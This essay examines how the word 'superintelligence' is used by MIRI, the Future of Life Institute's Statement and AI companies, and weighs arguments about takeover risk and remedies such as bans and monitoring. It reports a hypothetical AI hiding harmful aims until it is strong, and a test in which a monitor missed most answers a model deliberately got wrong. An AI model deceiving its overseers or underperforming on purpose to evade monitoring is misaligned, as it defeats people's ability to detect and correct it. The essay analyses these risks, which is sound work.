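Some people who worry about AI never stopped saying "superintelligence". They think the milder descriptions leave out the main danger, a machine that people cannot outwit, and that anyone who plans for a weaker machine will plan badly. The best known of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares now leads. They set out their case in MIRI's essay *The Problem* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it (Hiscott 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

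### Two thousand skills to one

MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. This definition compares AI with humans on each capacity, so it doesn't require combining the capacities into a total score, but "all" is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all". A machine that surpassed everyone at science and war but not at making coffee would not qualify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect people to stay ahead at something, could therefore deny that superintelligence in this sense will ever exist.

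However, the argument requires much less than the definition describes. MIRI relies mainly on one ability, developing technology, to explain how a superintelligence would win. A machine far ahead in technology would have a decisive strategic advantage for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the single-scale objection in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the book's website. They write that if you are better at one thing and your sister is better at another, it may be hard to compare you, but if she is better at two thousand things, it seems "a little silly" to insist that you are level. They claim only that AI is getting better at an ever-wider range of skills, not that they know the exact intelligence of ChatGPT, a human or a fruit fly.

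The result of counting skills also depends on how they are divided. If acorn-finding were split into two thousand skills, a squirrel could come out ahead. The reply works if one side wins under any reasonable division of the tasks. AI did not have such a lead in late 2026, when it still failed most freelance projects, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about where AI is heading.

The book treats intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting events and steering them towards a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the website, explains why logarithms are a good way to score predictions. Suppose an AI gives a blue sky an 80% chance, and dry ground a 50% chance if the sky is blue. If both happen, a marker could treat this as two correct predictions or as one prediction with a 40% chance. Logarithms give the same total either way:

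$$\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.5 = \ln 0.4$$

The score still depends on what the AI has to predict, and steering can't be scored until someone chooses the outcomes. But readers can judge the book's arguments without this mathematics, as the website says.

### No ceiling at human level

*General intelligence* points out that nobody knows whether thinking that works on a very wide range of problems comes with roughly human ability. It is easy to assume that it does, because people are the only known example of such thinking.

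MIRI gives several reasons to expect machines to become much smarter than humans. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes get ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Humans are far from the limit of what is possible in basic scientific skills such as mental arithmetic. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without studying any human games. AI could also help redesign itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

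None of this requires AI to improve evenly. MIRI expects weak systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, but it disagrees with them about whether the weaknesses will last.

MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so that each does about 192 years of thinking every week. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific *progress*, which is a mistake because, as it later admits, experiments would slow the scientists down. It expects fast thinkers to plan more carefully and test less, as designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments on them are quick. That would reduce the delay Pinker described but not remove it.

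### "As soon as AI can do X at all"

The most disputed claim in MIRI's essay is that "as soon as AI can do X at all", or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability to do X". Critics replied that this is false for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in photographs. It is true of Go only if "doing X at all" means beating a leading professional. In chess, computers could beat some amateurs by the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

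One defender of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated, and suggested the weaker claim that people usually fall behind within a few years once AI can compete with professionals at a task. This fits the evidence much better. Programming horizons took about three years to grow from four minutes (GPT-4) to twelve hours (Claude Opus 4.6), and the models were useful to programmers for most of that time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to combine superhuman insight with bizarre errors even within a single field, which may make it hard to say when AI "can do X".

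If machines about as good as people at programming, hacking and research arrive a few years before superintelligence, researchers can study them and use them for safety work, and everyone can see what is coming. One critic guessed that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

### Learning from a baby dragon

MIRI doubts that practice on weaker machines would help enough. Developers now improve their models by correcting the failures they observe and by rewarding answers that human raters like. These methods depend on people surviving the failures and understanding the answers. If AI stayed at human level, people could mostly do both, so testing, supervision and correction would be reasonable remedies. Karnofsky's argument about huge numbers of copies is still a reason not to rely completely on these remedies. A superintelligence could propose plans that nobody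 understood, and the first serious failure might kill everyone.

Testing may also fail to show how an AI would use real power. MIRI compares it to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse the power of the office. Burying the machine underground with no connection to anyone would make it safe but useless, since people build AI to affect the world.

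Another defender of the essay imagined a city raising a dragon. The keepers can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but they survive only if those lessons still hold once the dragon can burn the city down. That is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. A critic answered that lessons often carry over to new situations, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The critic is right that a new situation doesn't by itself make failure likely. But AI differs from most machines because an AI with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until it was strong. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, a monitor missed most of the answers that the model deliberately got wrong, which suggests that people might not notice such a deception. The tests don't show that a model has harmful aims. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively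 and soon. Their arguments make the danger believable but don't justify a number anywhere near that high.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The word reached a much wider public in October 2025 through the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 30-word call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is weaker than MIRI's because it leaves out physical skills and the word "essentially" allows a few exceptions.

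The people who signed the petition to ban superintelligence agreed on little else. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. Hardin, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A petition for a narrower limit, such as a threshold for AI hacking ability, would probably not have drawn both Bannon and Prince Harry.

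The wording drew criticism at once. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collected much of it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign, since enforcing it might require a global body with practically unchecked power. Ball also didn't see how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if the ban stopped them from doing the necessary work. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply called for never building it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions for lifting the ban were there to win over people like Ball.

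Scott Alexander defended vague statements because they let people learn that others share their concern and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

Ball seems right about that. An inspector can see a child in a factory, but a ban on superintelligence has to work before one exists. Hernandez found the same difficulty in defining AGI by its outcome. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. That is sensible, but someone would have to estimate the chance, probably from a model's computing power and its results on tests of particular abilities. A law with "superintelligence" in its title would therefore still need other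 measures to enforce it.

### The companies' superintelligence

AI companies had meanwhile begun using the word to name their goal. In June 2025, Meta invested \$15 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new "Superintelligence Lab". According to Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, the name helped Meta justify its spending and recruit researchers. Also in June, Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*.

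Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Altman thought "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and that he told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would eventually run a large company better than any executive, including himself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* quotes another prediction from the speech, that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. This prediction treats human and machine thought as amounts of the same thing that can be added together, which is what Kelly objected to.

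OpenAI's policy report in April was more careful. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) describes the report's warning that superintelligent systems could outperform the smartest people even when those people use AI. The warning at least compares AI with people who use it, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin reports that the first of these limits would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities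 grow.

They suggest perplexity as the measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, because people are worse at predicting the next piece of text than even small, old language models. By that measure, AI passed people years ago. Whether people can still monitor a model is a much better test, and it doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

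The proposal also doesn't set the first limit, choose anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but the proposal doesn't yet contain a rule that a company could break.

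### From words to remedies

People who describe the danger differently tend to reach for different remedies.

| The danger | Usual remedy | What someone has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A ban or a long delay | Who has large numbers of AI chips, and what they run on them | Nobody knows how close is too close |
| Particular abilities | Tests, safeguards and restricted release | What each model can do | The list may omit an ability, or a model may hide one |
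| Large numbers of agents | Monitoring, limits on access and a way to shut agents down | What the agents are doing | Too many actions for people to review, and AI monitors that may miss the same things |

MIRI wants a worldwide ban, with an "off switch" as a first step. Governments would track AI chips, confine advanced work to a few secure, monitored sites, and decide in advance who could order a shutdown. Because the system would control hardware, nobody would have to measure a machine's intelligence to use it. It could also help with lesser accidents, such as agents that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. An off switch is therefore almost as relevant to worries about huge numbers of agents as it is to worries about superintelligence.

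Writers who kept the word don't all want a ban, either. Altman wanted global oversight like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040, because it believes people can slow it down but not prevent it.

Still, MIRI's essay gives reasons to think each of the other descriptions could lead people to the wrong remedy. Tests for listed abilities cover the attacks people have thought of, but MIRI says we could anticipate a hundred and still "not have scratched the surface". Calling AI transformative groups it with electricity, which does not try to outwit people. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" suggests that the first country to build superintelligence will control it, but MIRI expects superintelligence to destroy its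 makers along with everyone else, in which case no country would win the race Aschenbrenner describes.

### What the word costs

The same openness makes the argument hard to check. MIRI says nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a chess player can't predict the moves of a program that is certain to beat them. But chess has fixed rules and both players start with equal forces, while people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and money. Someone who doubts that intelligence overcomes such advantages learns little from the claim that the machine would find a way.

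The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts much of the evidence but rejects the conclusion. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he responds to Anthropic employees who had said AI might kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that building one would take many more technical breakthroughs. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complains that after ChatGPT appeared, people went from asking what such a machine would do to assuming it was coming.

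The progress of 2026 makes Newport's confidence about the missing breakthroughs hard to justify. Yet he calls the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack reckless and expects more "cyber mayhem". He thinks the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them careless, so he wants someone to intervene. MIRI also wants to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is trying to get people to take superintelligence seriously.

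Newport's doubts about superintelligence don't address a risk that one of his readers raised in reply. Even without superintelligence, the reader wrote, large swarms of agents working at machine speed could exploit small flaws in banking and communications systems faster than people could fix them.
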